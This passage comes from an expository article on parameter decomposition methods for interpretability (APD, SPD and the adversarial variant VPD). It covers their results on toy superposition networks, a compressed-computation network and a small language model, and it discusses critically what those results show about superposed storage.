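4. For each input, add up its selected components and run the network on this sum alone, together with the biases.
5. Compute the three losses and change every component slightly to reduce the total.

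Braun and colleagues repeated this 20,000 times. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Sharkey, one of the developers, explained why the components specialise. Suppose two components both respond to the first feature, one slightly more than the other. In some batches, only the stronger one is selected. Training then makes it better at producing the right output for that feature, which raises its attribution the next time the feature appears.

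### How close the components came

APD found components that closely match the columns of W, and their sum equals W. Braun and colleagues also decomposed a larger version of the network, with 40 features in 10 dimensions. They used 50 components because some tend to become unused during training.

For each column of W, they looked for the component whose own version of that column points most nearly in the same direction. They then averaged the cosine of the angle between the two and the ratio of their lengths. A perfect match would score 1 on both:

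| Network | Cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

The cosines correspond to angles of about 4 and 5 degrees, so the directions are nearly right. The lengths are too short, by about 11% in the small network and 6.5% in the large one. Since the components still add up to W, most of each column is in one component and the rest must be in others. The shortfall is proportionally larger in the square of the length, which is what the output depends on. In the idealised pentagon, a component at 0.893 of the proper length would on its own return 0.49 for a feature at full strength, compared with 0.69 for the whole network.

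Braun and colleagues speculated that this shrinkage was a compromise between two losses, since shorter components lower the simplicity loss but reproduce the output less well. They also suspected interference between features. When the first and third features together make the network wrongly output the second, their components can reproduce the mistake only if they contain some of the second column. The second feature's component must then contain that much less of it, or the components would no longer sum to W. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that a successor method recovered the lengths to within about 1%, so the shrinkage probably comes from APD and not from the network. They also report that APD finds the expected mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings.

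The small network was harder to decompose than the larger one. To get APD to work on it, Braun and colleagues had to take the derivatives from the sum of the components, which did not help with other networks. They attributed the difficulty to the amount of interference in such a small space. Sharkey gave Filan a related explanation: gradient descent struggles to move vectors past each other in two dimensions, whereas in more dimensions they have room to go around. He described the larger network as easier but "still pretty hard". Apollo Research, the organisation behind the work, wrote in its announcement of APD that the toy results had taken a lot of tuning. It also said that some mechanisms were still mixed together, and attributed this to the fixed number of active components.

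### Tuning towards a known answer

That number, k, is the setting that most weakens the result. Sharkey told Filan that because the developers knew the ground truth of their toy networks, they could search for values of k that recovered it. The right value is not obvious even to someone who knows how often the features occur. An average input contains 0.25 active features in the small network and 2 in the large one, but the reported values of k were 0.211 and 1. Someone decomposing an unfamiliar network would have no known answer to tune k towards. The experiment shows that APD can reach the expected decomposition under some settings, but not that it would have found that decomposition if the developers hadn't known the answer.

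The two scores also don't measure whether APD split the network. They compare each column of W with the same column of the best-matching component and ignore the rest of that component, so a "decomposition" that left W in one piece would score exactly 1 on both. A plot of the individual components is better evidence that APD split the small network, because it shows that each component has essentially a single column.

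The ground truth is also somewhat circular. Braun and colleagues argued that the five column matrices are the network's mechanisms because they are faithful, minimal and simple, which are the properties APD optimises. A match between APD's components and these matrices shows that the optimisation works, but it can't show that the three criteria identify real mechanisms. Sharkey said he had not decided whether a network has a true decomposition or only a best explanation, even when its designer had a decomposition in mind. The circularity seems fairly harmless for this network, because its five features vary separately and anyone describing the task would probably divide it the same way.

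Filan also worried that the test was too "representation-y". The network only stores features and reads them out again, so finding its mechanisms amounts to finding its representations. A harder test would involve several steps of computation. Sharkey agreed that this was a reasonable concern, but said his team had found it difficult to train more complicated networks while remaining sure of the ground truth.

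The bigger limitation for the connectionist claim is that the five mechanisms do not share any weights. Each column of W consists of two weights that serve only one feature. The columns overlap as directions in the hidden layer, so this is a case of feature superposition, but it isn't superposed storage even on the weak reading. The memory for roses and steaks did meet that reading, since both pairs used all sixteen of its weights. Recovering the columns was a real test of APD, because it was given no information about the boundaries between mechanisms and could have returned any mixture of the columns. But a connectionist could accept the result, because nobody claimed that knowledge is inseparable in a network where each item has its own weights. Braun and colleagues came closer to the disputed case with a network that computes 100 functions on 50 neurons, where different functions have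 to use the same neurons.

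## Stochastic decomposition and a layer that does not split

Five months after APD, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) to fix three faults of the older method: its memory use, its need for k (the average number of active components per input) to be set in advance, and its reliance on attributions. With 1,000 components, APD uses as much memory as 1,000 copies of the network. When its attributions are wrong, training adjusts the wrong components.

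### Predicting what can be removed

SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents:

```
W = u1 v1^T + u2 v2^T + ... + uC vC^T
```

Storing one u and one v takes one number per row and one per column of the matrix, so for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix the pair takes 2,000 numbers, while a full matrix takes a million. The number of subcomponents, C, can be larger than the rank of the matrix, and it must be larger to find all five columns of W in the five-feature network. Bushnaq and colleagues could group the subcomponents into full components by eye because they knew what their toy networks contained.

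SPD replaces k with a causal importance g, which it assigns to every subcomponent on every input. This number, from 0 to 1, is the minimum fraction of the subcomponent that must be kept. If g is 0.95, removing up to 5% of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. If g is 0, any amount can be removed, and if g is 1, all of it has to stay.

Measuring g directly would mean testing too many combinations of removals on each input, so SPD trains a very small network for each subcomponent to predict g. In the five-feature experiment, these predictors had one hidden layer of 16 neurons. Each predictor receives a single number, the dot product of v with the layer's current input, and SPD clips the predictor's output to between 0 and 1. For a subcomponent that matches the first column of W, the dot product is proportional to the strength of the first feature, so the predictor only has to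 learn how strong the feature must be before the column matters.

The predicted importance sets a lower limit on a random mask:

```
m = g + (1 - g) × r        r drawn evenly from 0 to 1
```

With an importance of g = 0.2 and a random draw of r = 0.5, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and SPD keeps 60% of the subcomponent. Another draw of r could give any mask between 0.2 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always has a mask of 1.

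One training step goes as follows:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs (4,096 of them for the five-feature network).
2. Predict the importance of every subcomponent on every input.
3. Draw a random r for each one and compute the masks.
4. Multiply the subcomponents by their masks, add them up, and run the network on the resulting weights.
5. Compute the losses, and change the subcomponents and the predictors slightly to reduce the total.

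The losses are

```
faithfulness   = mean over all weights of (W - sum of subcomponents)²
reconstruction = D( output with masks, original output )
importance     = sum of g^p over all subcomponents
total          = faithfulness + β1 × reconstruction
                 + β2 × layerwise reconstruction + β3 × importance
```

Masking every matrix at once makes the reconstruction loss noisy, so SPD adds a layerwise version that masks one matrix at a time.

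With the reconstruction losses alone, every predictor could give an importance of 1, since nothing would then be removed. The importance loss pushes these values down. If an output of 1 depends entirely on one subcomponent, a mask of m leaves an error of 1 − m, and the average squared error over all masks between the predicted importance g and 1 is (1 − g)²/3. For the five-feature network, Bushnaq and colleagues set p to 1 and β3 to 0.003. With one reconstruction loss of weight 1, the sum (1 − g)²/3 + 0.003g is lowest at g = 0.9955, so the subcomponent keeps nearly its full importance. If β3 were 2/3 or more, the lowest point would be at g = 0, and SPD would treat the subcomponent as unneeded even though the output depends on it. Importances that stay well below 1 on most inputs are therefore a warning that β3 is too high.

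### Why the masks are random

A simpler method would remove every part rated unimportant and compare the outputs, but it would miss a large matrix Q and its negative −Q, because the two cancel in the sum. SPD masks them separately, with masks r1 and r2, which leaves (r1 − r2) × Q. The average square of r1 − r2 is 1/6, so if Q affects the output in proportion to its size, the average squared error is a sixth of what Q alone would cause. Rating both parts as important would remove the error but raise the importance loss. Shrinking both to nothing removes the error without raising that loss, and training can do this because it leaves the sum unchanged.

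The possible masks for two unneeded parts form a square, with the original network at one corner and the network without either part at the opposite corner. The simple method checks only that opposite corner, whereas random masks check points all over the square. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, Goodfire's own summary of SPD, compares this to Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks out of a tower without toppling it. A block that is loose at the start may be holding up the tower once others are gone, and removing parts in random combinations can reveal such cases.

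Random masks also help training. APD trains a component to improve the output only on inputs where it selected that component, so a wrong selection can be hard to undo. In SPD, even a subcomponent with an importance of 0 usually stays partly switched on, which lets the reconstruction loss correct it.

A subcomponent with high causal importance might still fail Andy Clark's test, on which a belief caused an action only if the agent would not have acted without it. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that later parts of a network sometimes make up for a missing earlier part. Removing an important subcomponent might then leave the output intact.

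SPD draws only one set of masks per input at each step, so it can miss a harmful combination that is rarely drawn. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that nobody applying SPD had measured how well the output holds up under the worst combination. Their adversarial method searches for that combination.

### The five-feature network again

Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for the five-feature network. Five of them each learned one column of W, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The scores below use the same measures as for APD:

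| Network | SPD cosine | SPD length ratio | APD length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 1.010 | 0.935 |

SPD's subcomponents have rank one from the start, so it omits the simplicity loss that probably helped to shorten APD's components. The importance loss lowers g slightly, but this only allows masks slightly below 1 and doesn't shorten the subcomponent.

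The cosine is also better evidence here than it was for APD, where leaving W undivided would have given a perfect score. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so its columns all lie along a single line, whereas no two columns of the pentagon lie along the same line. One subcomponent can therefore match only one column of W, and a cosine of 1.000 for all five columns requires five different subcomponents.

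The result held across different random starting points and took less tuning than APD, but it still took some. The larger network used a β3 of 0.0001 and a p of 2, though Bushnaq and colleagues expected many values of p to work. In theory, any β3 above zero would be enough if the loss had no random noise, the computer made no rounding errors and unneeded mechanisms had no influence at all on the output. The pentagon breaks the last condition because its features interfere with each other. Goodfire concedes that SPD "still exhibits non-trivial sensitivity" to its settings and that the developers had tested it only on networks where they knew what to look for.

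### Five parts and two parts

The more informative experiment adds a matrix to the middle of the network:

```
x-hat = ReLU(W^T I W x + b)
```

Here I is the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. The network still copies five features through two dimensions, but it now has a layer that applies the same operation to every feature. Bushnaq and colleagues expected SPD to find one subcomponent for each column of W and two for the identity, since two is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that can sum to a rank-two matrix.

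SPD found exactly these seven, although it again had 20 subcomponents available for W. In the larger network, which has a ten-by-ten identity matrix, it found 40 subcomponents for W and 10 for the identity matrix. The subcomponents matched the columns of W in direction as closely as before, with length ratios of 0.992 and 1.031. APD had failed to find the expected mechanisms in these networks.

Bushnaq and colleagues also expected almost all of the identity's subcomponents to be important on every input, though they did not report the measured importances. Blank inputs are an exception, because the identity then receives only zeros. For other inputs, the idealised pentagon shows how far the identity could be divided. A rank-one part of the identity is idle on a feature only if it reads a direction at right angles to that feature's hidden direction. Since no two of the five features' hidden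 directions lie on the same line, a part can be idle on at most one feature.

The ReLU doesn't help here, although it did at the output of the ordinary five-feature network. When one feature is active at full strength, the outputs for its two neighbours are exactly at the threshold, so any change to the hidden activations would either alter the active output or push a neighbour above zero. Therefore, if the identity is divided into two parts, at least three of the five features need both, so the average is at least 1.6 parts per feature.

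The two parts have no meaning individually. The identity can be divided like this:

```
1  0     1  0     0  0
0  1  =  0  0  +  0  1
```

or like this:

```
1  0     0.5  0.5      0.5 -0.5
0  1  =  0.5  0.5  +  -0.5  0.5
```

It can also be divided along any other two directions that aren't on the same line. The importance loss mildly favours divisions in which two of the features need only one part each, but the five features form ten possible pairs, and the loss favours all ten equally. Bushnaq and colleagues make a similar point about a block in another toy network. Its subcomponents can point in any directions, which does not matter because they are always active together and add up to the right matrix. Interpreting one of them on its own would be misleading, because its direction is an accident of training.

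### Would five parts have been better?

In the online discussion of the paper by Bushnaq and colleagues, a commenter argued that when five features pass through a layer, the important structure is five rank-one maps, one for each feature, and that SPD had missed it. One of the developers disagreed, arguing that if the layer applies one linear operation to everything, splitting it by feature would be a mistake. In the developer's view, SPD should split a matrix only when the network does different things with different features, usually with the help of a nonlinear function.

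In the pentagon, the natural map for the first feature is w1 w1^T, which reads the feature's direction and writes it back. This does the job perfectly for the first feature alone. The trouble comes with the sum:

```
w1 w1^T + w2 w2^T + w3 w3^T + w4 w4^T + w5 w5^T = 2.5 × I
```

For the five maps to sum to the identity, we have to multiply each by 0.4. But then the first map supplies only 40% of the first feature, and the other four supply the rest. So the maps can't each have the right strength and also sum to the identity.

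A decomposition could try to cheat by keeping the maps at full strength and adding two rank-one fillers that sum to −1.5 × I. The total is then exactly the identity. When only the first feature is active, the decomposition declares its map important and everything else unneeded. Removing all the unneeded parts gives the correct output with one important part instead of two, so a method that tested only this removal would prefer the fake. Other combinations expose it:

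| Parts kept, with the first feature at full strength | Network's output |
|---|---|
| All parts (the original network) | (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| First map only | (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| First map and the fillers | (0, 0, 0.10, 0.10, 0) |
| All five maps, without the fillers | (2.19, 0.46, 0, 0, 0.46) |

With the fillers but not the other maps, the network misses the first feature and falsely detects two others. With the other maps but not the fillers, its output is more than three times the right value, and there are two false detections. Random masks mix these errors, so the reconstruction loss stays high. Bushnaq and colleagues make the same argument for any mechanism that needs two subcomponents. They argue that if a decomposition replaces the two with many specialised ones, random masks switch on too many at once, and the result is too large and points in the wrong direction.

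This is also why giving SPD more subcomponents does not divide the identity further. Each extra part is unneeded for at most one feature, so three parts raise the average number needed per feature to at least 2.4, and five parts raise it to at least 4. Splitting a needed subcomponent in half would double the importance loss, because removing either half would change the output and so both would have an importance of about 1. A spare subcomponent adds the least loss when it shrinks to zero.

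Methods that imitate a layer's activations do not require their parts to add up to its weights. One such method trains a transcoder, a wider and sparsely active substitute for the layer. If the layer computes the identity, a transcoder could use one unit for each feature, and a larger one could use more units for narrower ranges of input, which would make its description sparser and more accurate. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues later wrote that they had never seen SPD split features in any network they decomposed, including toy models, but they published the counts of subcomponents in use at several capacities only for their language model.

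### What an undivided block can mean

The identity matrix can be read as a memory of the kind McClelland and colleagues described. It links each of five patterns to itself, and the Hebb rule would build it by adding the five maps, each at a strength of 0.4. Each item contributes its own matrix, as the rose and the steak did, but these patterns overlap, so their contributions can't be separated. Removing the first feature's map lowers that feature's output from 0.69 to 0.29 without erasing it, and also lowers the outputs for the third and fourth features to 0.43 and those for the second and fifth to 0.65. No part of this matrix belongs to a single item, which matches the strong reading of superposed storage.

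SPD can therefore give a result that favours the connectionists. If a method always produced small, separate parts, finding them would not be evidence that the weights were separable. In the same run, SPD divided one rank-two matrix into five parts and left another matrix undivided. A learned matrix with no separable parts should likewise yield subcomponents that are nearly all needed together. "Pass everything on" completely describes such a block when the matrix is the identity, but it would leave most of what a learned high-rank matrix does unexplained.

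Bushnaq and colleagues inserted the identity matrix by hand, so the experiment tests SPD but is not evidence about how networks store what they learn. Whether a block divides also depends on the inputs, as it did for the four-weight layer. The identity would divide cleanly if the network received only the first two features, one at a time. In a 2026 discussion of the language-model work by Bushnaq and colleagues, one of the developers accepted that the approach would struggle to separate pieces of computation in the same layer if all of them were used at every position in every text, or if they were always used together. An undivided block in a trained network could therefore be one mechanism or several that are always used together in the data.

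The decomposition also depends on the settings. In another toy network, Bushnaq and colleagues raised the importance penalty without adding subcomponents, and a block broke into narrower parts. They later traced this to a bug. They had let predicted importances fall slightly below zero to keep training from stalling.

Bushnaq and colleagues proposed repeating the identity experiment as a control in networks whose mechanisms are unknown. One could insert an identity matrix into a language model and check whether SPD returns it as a single high-rank block. If SPD split the inserted matrix into narrow parts, there would be little reason to trust the narrow parts it found in the surrounding learned matrices.

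## One hundred functions on fifty neurons

The methods were tested on toy networks. The one closest to superposed storage takes in 100 numbers and has to return x + ReLU(x) for each, which is 2x if x is positive and x if it is negative. It has only 50 neurons to compute the 100 ReLUs. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation and chose it because networks trained on realistic tasks may also perform more computations than they have neurons.

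### How the neurons share the work

The network is built around a residual stream, a list of 1,000 numbers that runs from the input to the output. The neurons read from the stream and add their results back to it:

```
stream  = W_E x                            1,000 numbers
neurons = ReLU( W_in × stream )            50 numbers
output  = W_U × ( stream + W_out × neurons )
```

W_E gives each input its own random direction of length 1 in the stream, and W_U reads the same directions at the end. The stream therefore returns x by itself, with small errors because random directions are not exactly at right angles, and the neurons only have to add ReLU(x). Training leaves W_E and W_U fixed and adjusts W_in and W_out, which have 50,000 weights each. Each training input was zero 99% of the time and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1, so on average one input was active at a time.

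A simple solution gives one neuron to each of 50 functions, which it computes perfectly, and ignores the other 50. The output for an ignored function is wrong by ReLU(x), whose square averages 1/6 when the input is active. Averaged over all 100 functions, the squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network does better than this baseline and treats all 100 inputs about equally.

To see which neurons compute which function, Braun and colleagues defined a neuron's contribution to function i as how strongly it reads input i multiplied by how strongly its own output affects output i. If a neuron reads input 42 with strength 0.5 and affects output 42 with strength 0.4, its contribution is 0.2, and it adds 0.2x to the output when input 42 alone is active and positive. The contributions of all the neurons that switch on should add up to 1. In the trained network they add up to about 0.6,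 so an input of 1 gives an output of about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues attributed the shortfall to the squared-error loss, since larger output weights would also amplify the errors in the other outputs.

Each function uses several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several functions. The functions also share individual weights. An input's random direction has an entry in each of the stream's 1,000 dimensions, so each function contributes to every input weight of every neuron it uses, as the rose and the steak did in their sixteen-weight memory. This network therefore has superposed storage in the weak sense, unlike the five-feature network.

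### One component per function

APD had 130 components, each covering both W_in and W_out. Besides using the usual losses, Braun and colleagues trained it to reproduce the activity of the 50 neurons, because the active components might otherwise produce the right output by a different computation. APD learned components that each implement one of the 100 functions, using the same neurons as the original network. Their contributions were somewhat too small, like the columns APD found in the five-feature network.

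Braun and colleagues then tested whether the components were separable. They removed 50 of the 100 components at random. In one set of runs they kept the components for the active inputs, and in another they included them among the 50 removed. When only input 42 was active, at full strength, removing unrelated components barely changed the shape of the output, but removing component 42 destroyed it. Over the training data, the error stayed fairly low when the relevant components were kept and rose sharply when they were removed. This test removes unneeded components in many combinations, which APD's training does not do, but it never removes a component partially.

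The errors formed two peaks in both sets of runs because some components also carried part of another function. Suppose that component 7 holds part of function 42. In runs that keep component 42, component 7 is among the 50 removed about half the time, and the error on function 42 is high in those runs and low in the rest. In runs that remove component 42, the error is lower if component 7 remains.

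Some components computed extra functions partly because of k, the average number of components that APD selects per input. Braun and colleagues set k to 1.28, although the average number of active inputs is 1, so that a batch would almost never contain more active inputs than selected components. Most batches therefore had more selected components than active inputs, and APD used the surplus to spread some functions over several components. Lowering k to 1 reduced the spreading but produced more components that each computed two whole functions. Restricting every component to rank one in each layer largely solved both problems in a two-layer version of the network, because a rank-one matrix can't hold two whole functions.

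### One matrix divides, the other does not

Bushnaq and colleagues applied SPD to the same network and found something different in its second half:

| Matrix | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| W_in, from stream to neurons | 100 parts, one per function | 100 parts, one per function |
| W_out, from neurons to stream | 100 parts, roughly one per function | 50 parts that act as one block of rank 50 |

In W_in, a single input of 0.75 made only its own subcomponent important, and the subcomponents matched the original contributions more closely than APD's components had. In W_out, a single input made many of the 50 subcomponents important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat them as one component that passes the neurons' results back to the stream, much like the identity matrix that SPD had not divided by feature.

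They now think that APD's division of W_out was wrong, and they blame a poor choice of k. Some arithmetic supports them. If W_out is a single component, the network needs it whenever any input is active, which is 63% of the time, plus one component for each active function. That averages 1.63 components per input, but APD could select only 1.28, so it could not keep W_out whole without leaving out components that the network needed.

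Counting dimensions gives a reason that does not depend on either method. The 100 input directions lie in a stream of 1,000 dimensions, and none of them is a weighted sum of the others, so W_in can be divided cleanly into 100 rank-one parts, one per input. But W_out receives 100 patterns of activity over only 50 neurons. A part of W_out that belonged to one function would have to return zero for the other 99 patterns, and if those patterns span all 50 dimensions, only the zero matrix does this. In the five-feature network, a ReLU at the output hid small unwanted contributions. Nothing comparable follows W_out here, so some of APD's 100 output parts must have been active when their functions were not.

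Algebra guarantees that W_in can be divided cleanly, so SPD's 100 parts are no evidence of how training organised the network. Finding them still counts somewhat in SPD's favour, because they are the best parts by its own standard, with only one needed for each active input.

The undivided block is more informative because it suggests that the functions share neurons. In a network that followed the baseline, with one neuron per function, W_out would divide into 50 parts that each served a single function. SPD did not find such a division in the trained network.

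The result is mixed evidence for the connectionist claim. Removing function 42's part of W_in would delete that function. The network would then return x for that input instead of x + ReLU(x), and the other 99 functions would still work whenever input 42 was inactive. A network can evidently share its weights among many items and still allow the removal of one. But removal is easy here because each input has its own direction. Ramsey and colleagues encoded sixteen propositions in six dimensions, so each proposition could not have its own part of the input weights. And in the network that SPD decomposed, no function has its own part of W_out, so half of the decomposed weights fit the strong reading.

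### A ground truth that changed

Braun and colleagues presented this network as one with known ground-truth mechanisms, which APD identified with a small error. Bushnaq and colleagues later wrote that they had originally been unsure whether W_out contained one mechanism per function or a single mechanism for all of them. They settled on a single mechanism after seeing SPD's result.

So the network cannot count as a case in which SPD recovered a known answer for W_out, even though Bushnaq and colleagues list it among their successes. A decomposition can't be scored against an answer it was used to determine. They also preferred SPD's version because it reproduces the original computations more cleanly, has no components that serve a second function, and fits predictions from a mathematical framework for such networks that was unpublished at the time. The argument from dimensions also supports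 it, so SPD's answer is the more credible of the two. But the episode shows that a "known" ground truth may be unreliable when researchers trained the network and then inferred its mechanisms. The first method agreed with one of two plausible answers, and nobody could tell from that agreement that the answer was wrong.

### Changing the importance penalty

The decomposition SPD finds depends on β3, the weight of the loss that pushes predicted importances down. When β3 is too small, many subcomponents in W_in are important for a single input. At the value Bushnaq and colleagues consider right, one subcomponent in W_in is important for each input, and W_out has 50 subcomponents. When β3 is too large, W_out splits into roughly one subcomponent per function, and many of these also have small importances for other functions.

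Too large a penalty thus reproduces APD's mistake, but it also makes the highest importances drop far below 1 and the reconstruction losses rise. These signs would let a researcher reject the decomposition without knowing the right answer, which was not possible with k.

Too small a penalty is harder to recognise, because there is no reason to expect high reconstruction losses or low importances. It makes many subcomponents important at once, so the divisible matrix W_in looks somewhat like the undivided matrix W_out. Before accepting an undivided block as evidence for superposed storage, one would want to check that it stays undivided as the penalty is raised to the point where reconstruction begins to worsen.

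SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents for each matrix, so it could not have found more than 100 in W_in. Versions of the network with more than one layer provide a better test of the count.

### Functions spread over several layers

Braun and colleagues also divided the 50 neurons between two layers of 25. The second layer reads the stream after the first has added its results. The trained network computes each function with neurons from both layers, so a method that examined one layer at a time would find only part of each function. APD started with 200 components and again found components for individual functions, each using neurons in both layers. However, more of the components computed two functions than in the one-layer network.

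SPD found 100 parts here as well, although it started with 400 subcomponents per matrix. The two output matrices together formed a single block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues then tested SPD on a network with 102 functions and 51 neurons in three layers of 17, where APD had performed poorly because it was sensitive to its settings. Starting with 500 subcomponents per matrix, SPD found 102 parts on the input side and one block of rank 51 on the output side.

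These counts are stronger evidence than the count in the one-layer network because SPD could have found many more parts. Algebra also provides less of a guarantee that the later layers divide cleanly by function, because the stream there carries the results of earlier neurons as well as the original inputs. The division works only if those results do not disturb it much.

The extension across layers results partly from a choice by Bushnaq and colleagues, who joined subcomponents from different layers when the same inputs made them important. They also reported that results for both deeper networks varied with the random starting point. In the two-layer network, the neurons' contributions were slightly larger in the subcomponents than in the original, and the researchers could not explain why.

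Braun and colleagues set the weights of one network by hand, so they knew its mechanisms. It computes four wavy curves, each a sum of two cosine or sine terms, and four on-off inputs determine which curves it adds to the output. Each curve has its own ten neurons, usually scattered over the layers. APD mostly assigned each curve to its own component, but some weights ended up in the wrong component and others appeared where the original network had none. Braun and colleagues describe the published decomposition as "cherry-picked" from many runs and say that small changes in the settings led to large differences. They suspected that APD works badly on weights that did not come from training. The network is also a poor test of the connectionist claim, since its curves do not share neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues did not include it in their tests of SPD.

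### Does the network compute 100 functions?

Braun and colleagues avoided the term "computation in superposition", which means computing more nonlinear functions than a layer has neurons by relying on only a few of the functions being active at once. They suspected that their network depended on this sparsity less than it should. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, argue that the network's advantage comes from something other than computation in superposition.

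The source is the small error in the stream. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.03 in size, so each output receives every other input at roughly 3% of its strength. The training labels contain no such mixing. The neurons therefore have two tasks, computing the ReLUs and cancelling the unwanted mixture:

```
target for the neurons = ReLU(x) + M x
```

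Here M is a matrix of small random numbers, which amounts to noise in the labels. Bhagat and colleagues varied the magnitude of M and found that the network's advantage over the baseline grew with it and disappeared when M was zero. To check whether the noise merely helped training find a solution that would work without it, they took a network trained with the noise and continued training it without the noise. The error immediately rose to the baseline or above.

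The additional task probably makes the first one easier because the stream already comes close to the target for some combinations of inputs. The best straight-line approximation to x + ReLU(x) is 1.5x, and the random directions cause the stream to amplify some combinations and weaken others, by factors between about 0.5 and 1.7. Where the factor is close to 1.5, the neurons have little to add, so they can act mainly on the combinations that the stream weakens. Consistent with this, Bhagat and colleagues found that the directions of the 50 neurons lie mainly among the 50 combinations with the largest eigenvalues of M, which the stream passes on most weakly. They also derived a set of weights from M alone. These weights beat earlier baselines and showed a similar pattern of errors, but they did not match the trained network, so part of the solution remains unexplained.

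If Bhagat and colleagues are right, this network probably does not contain 100 mechanisms for 100 functions. Much of what its neurons do may be a shared correction to the stream in 50 directions. SPD would still divide W_in into 100 parts, because the input directions permit that division whatever the neurons compute. The parts show how to remove the network's response to one input, but not that the network learned a separate computation for each input. The undivided W_out fits their account at least as well as the original one. The network is still an example of shared weights, but it is a poor test of whether separate computations can be recovered from them.

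Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) ran a better test in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. They removed the residual stream's direct path to the output, which left no mixing for the network to exploit. With the usual squared error, the network learned 50 functions and ignored the rest. They then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Errors of 1 and 0 on two functions give about the same squared loss as errors of 0.7 and 0.7, but about twice the fourth-power loss. The new network learned all 100 functions about equally well, with a loss about 28 times lower than the baseline's. Every exponent above 2 that they tried gave the same kind of solution. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a study of how trained networks encode more items than they have dimensions, accepts both this result and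 the criticism of the original network.

Each function in the new network uses a group of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the groups of 10 to 12 functions. To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity that one input produced to another function's neurons. For every pair of functions with groups of equal size, the largest output was then the second function's. They also replaced the weights with a description that used only the groups and three numbers, which raised the loss by 13%.

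They plan to test APD and SPD on this network. Their account of it implies that W_in can again be divided into 100 parts, and that SPD should now divide W_out as well. A positive input switches on only its own five to seven neurons, so if W_out were divided by neuron, about 44 of its 50 parts would be unneeded for that input. Each part would serve about eleven functions. If SPD instead returned W_out as one block of rank 50, it would have missed a much sparser division, and the undivided block in the older network would be harder to trust.

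## Decomposing a 67-million-parameter language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. A decomposition of the five-feature network could be scored against the network's known columns, but nobody knows what mechanisms a language model contains. When Bushnaq and colleagues published their decomposition of a small language model in May 2026, they therefore had to judge it indirectly, mainly by how few parts each token needed and how well those parts reproduced the model's predictions. They used a new version of SPD called adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already taken.

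### What VPD adds to SPD

VPD keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents, its causal importances and its formula for masks, m = g + (1 − g) × r. SPD draws each r at random, and random draws rarely come near the worst case. Suppose the predictor rates 100 subcomponents as unneeded on some input. Half raise an output by 0.1 each, and the other half lower it by 0.1 each, so keeping them all gives the same output as removing them all. Random masks typically leave an error of about 0.3. Keeping only the 50 that raise the output would leave an error of 5, but random masks will practically never produce that combination.

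VPD searches for such combinations by gradient ascent. It repeatedly computes how the error changes with each r and moves every r slightly in the direction that increases the error. Suppose the cancelling pair Q and −Q have masks r1 and r2, and r1 starts out slightly larger than r2. Each step then raises r1 and lowers r2 until they reach 1 and 0. The squared error is then six times the average under random masks, so VPD incurs a large penalty for rating the two parts as unneeded just because they can be removed together.

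An unlimited search would also reject good decompositions. The 100 small effects in the example might be harmless interference, like the overlap between columns in the pentagon, and add up to a large effect only under a mask tuned to that one input. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search reuse its values of r. In training, VPD carries them over from one batch of texts to the next, so they have to do damage on texts they weren't tuned for. In evaluation, the search starts over but applies the same values to every text in the batch.

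SPD's subcomponents add up to the weights only approximately. VPD makes the sum exact by defining a remainder for each matrix:

```
remainder = W - (u1 v1^T + u2 v2^T + ... + uC vC^T)
```

The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the masks can remove any fraction of it. The remainder can have any rank and could hide a complicated computation, so VPD also has a loss that keeps it small.

The third addition is a penalty on frequent use. Rank one is not always simple enough, as a toy model called "ping pong" superposition illustrates. It fits 64 circuits, each a rank-one matrix, into layers of only 21 neurons. Only one circuit is active at a time, and groups of eight share the neurons they read from or write to. If eight circuits write the same direction u, their sum is

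```
u v1^T + u v2^T + ... + u v8^T = u (v1 + v2 + ... + v8)^T
```

which is again a rank-one matrix. The importance loss gives no reason to separate them. If each circuit is necessary at 100 token positions, eight separate parts cost 8 × 100 = 800, and one combined part also costs 800. The new penalty multiplies each use by a number that grows with the total:

```
frequency loss = sum over subcomponents of N × log2(1 + N)
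```

Here N is the sum of g^p for the subcomponent over the batch, and VPD divides the result by the number of token positions. Before that division, the penalty is 800 × log2(801), or about 7,700, for the combined part and about 5,300 in total for the eight separate parts. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in some of their decompositions, where a few subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product with the input was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. They justify the logarithm by arguing that a frequently used part must be stored more precisely, but they arrived at it largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best choice.

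### One training step

VPD also replaces SPD's tiny predictors, each of which took a single number as input, with one large network that predicts every importance at once. This network takes as input the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at every token position. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. Unlike the language model, it also uses later tokens when making predictions for a given position, which is reasonable if the language model sometimes computes a result at one position and uses it at a later one.

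A predictor this powerful could achieve a low loss just by switching on whichever parts happen to give the right output. Bushnaq and colleagues report that almost perfect reconstruction is trivial if the loss tests only the predictor's own masks. Random and adversarial masks make this shortcut harder, because a part that the predictor scores as unneeded may still be switched on.

A training step goes as follows:

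1. Run the language model on 64 texts of 512 tokens each.
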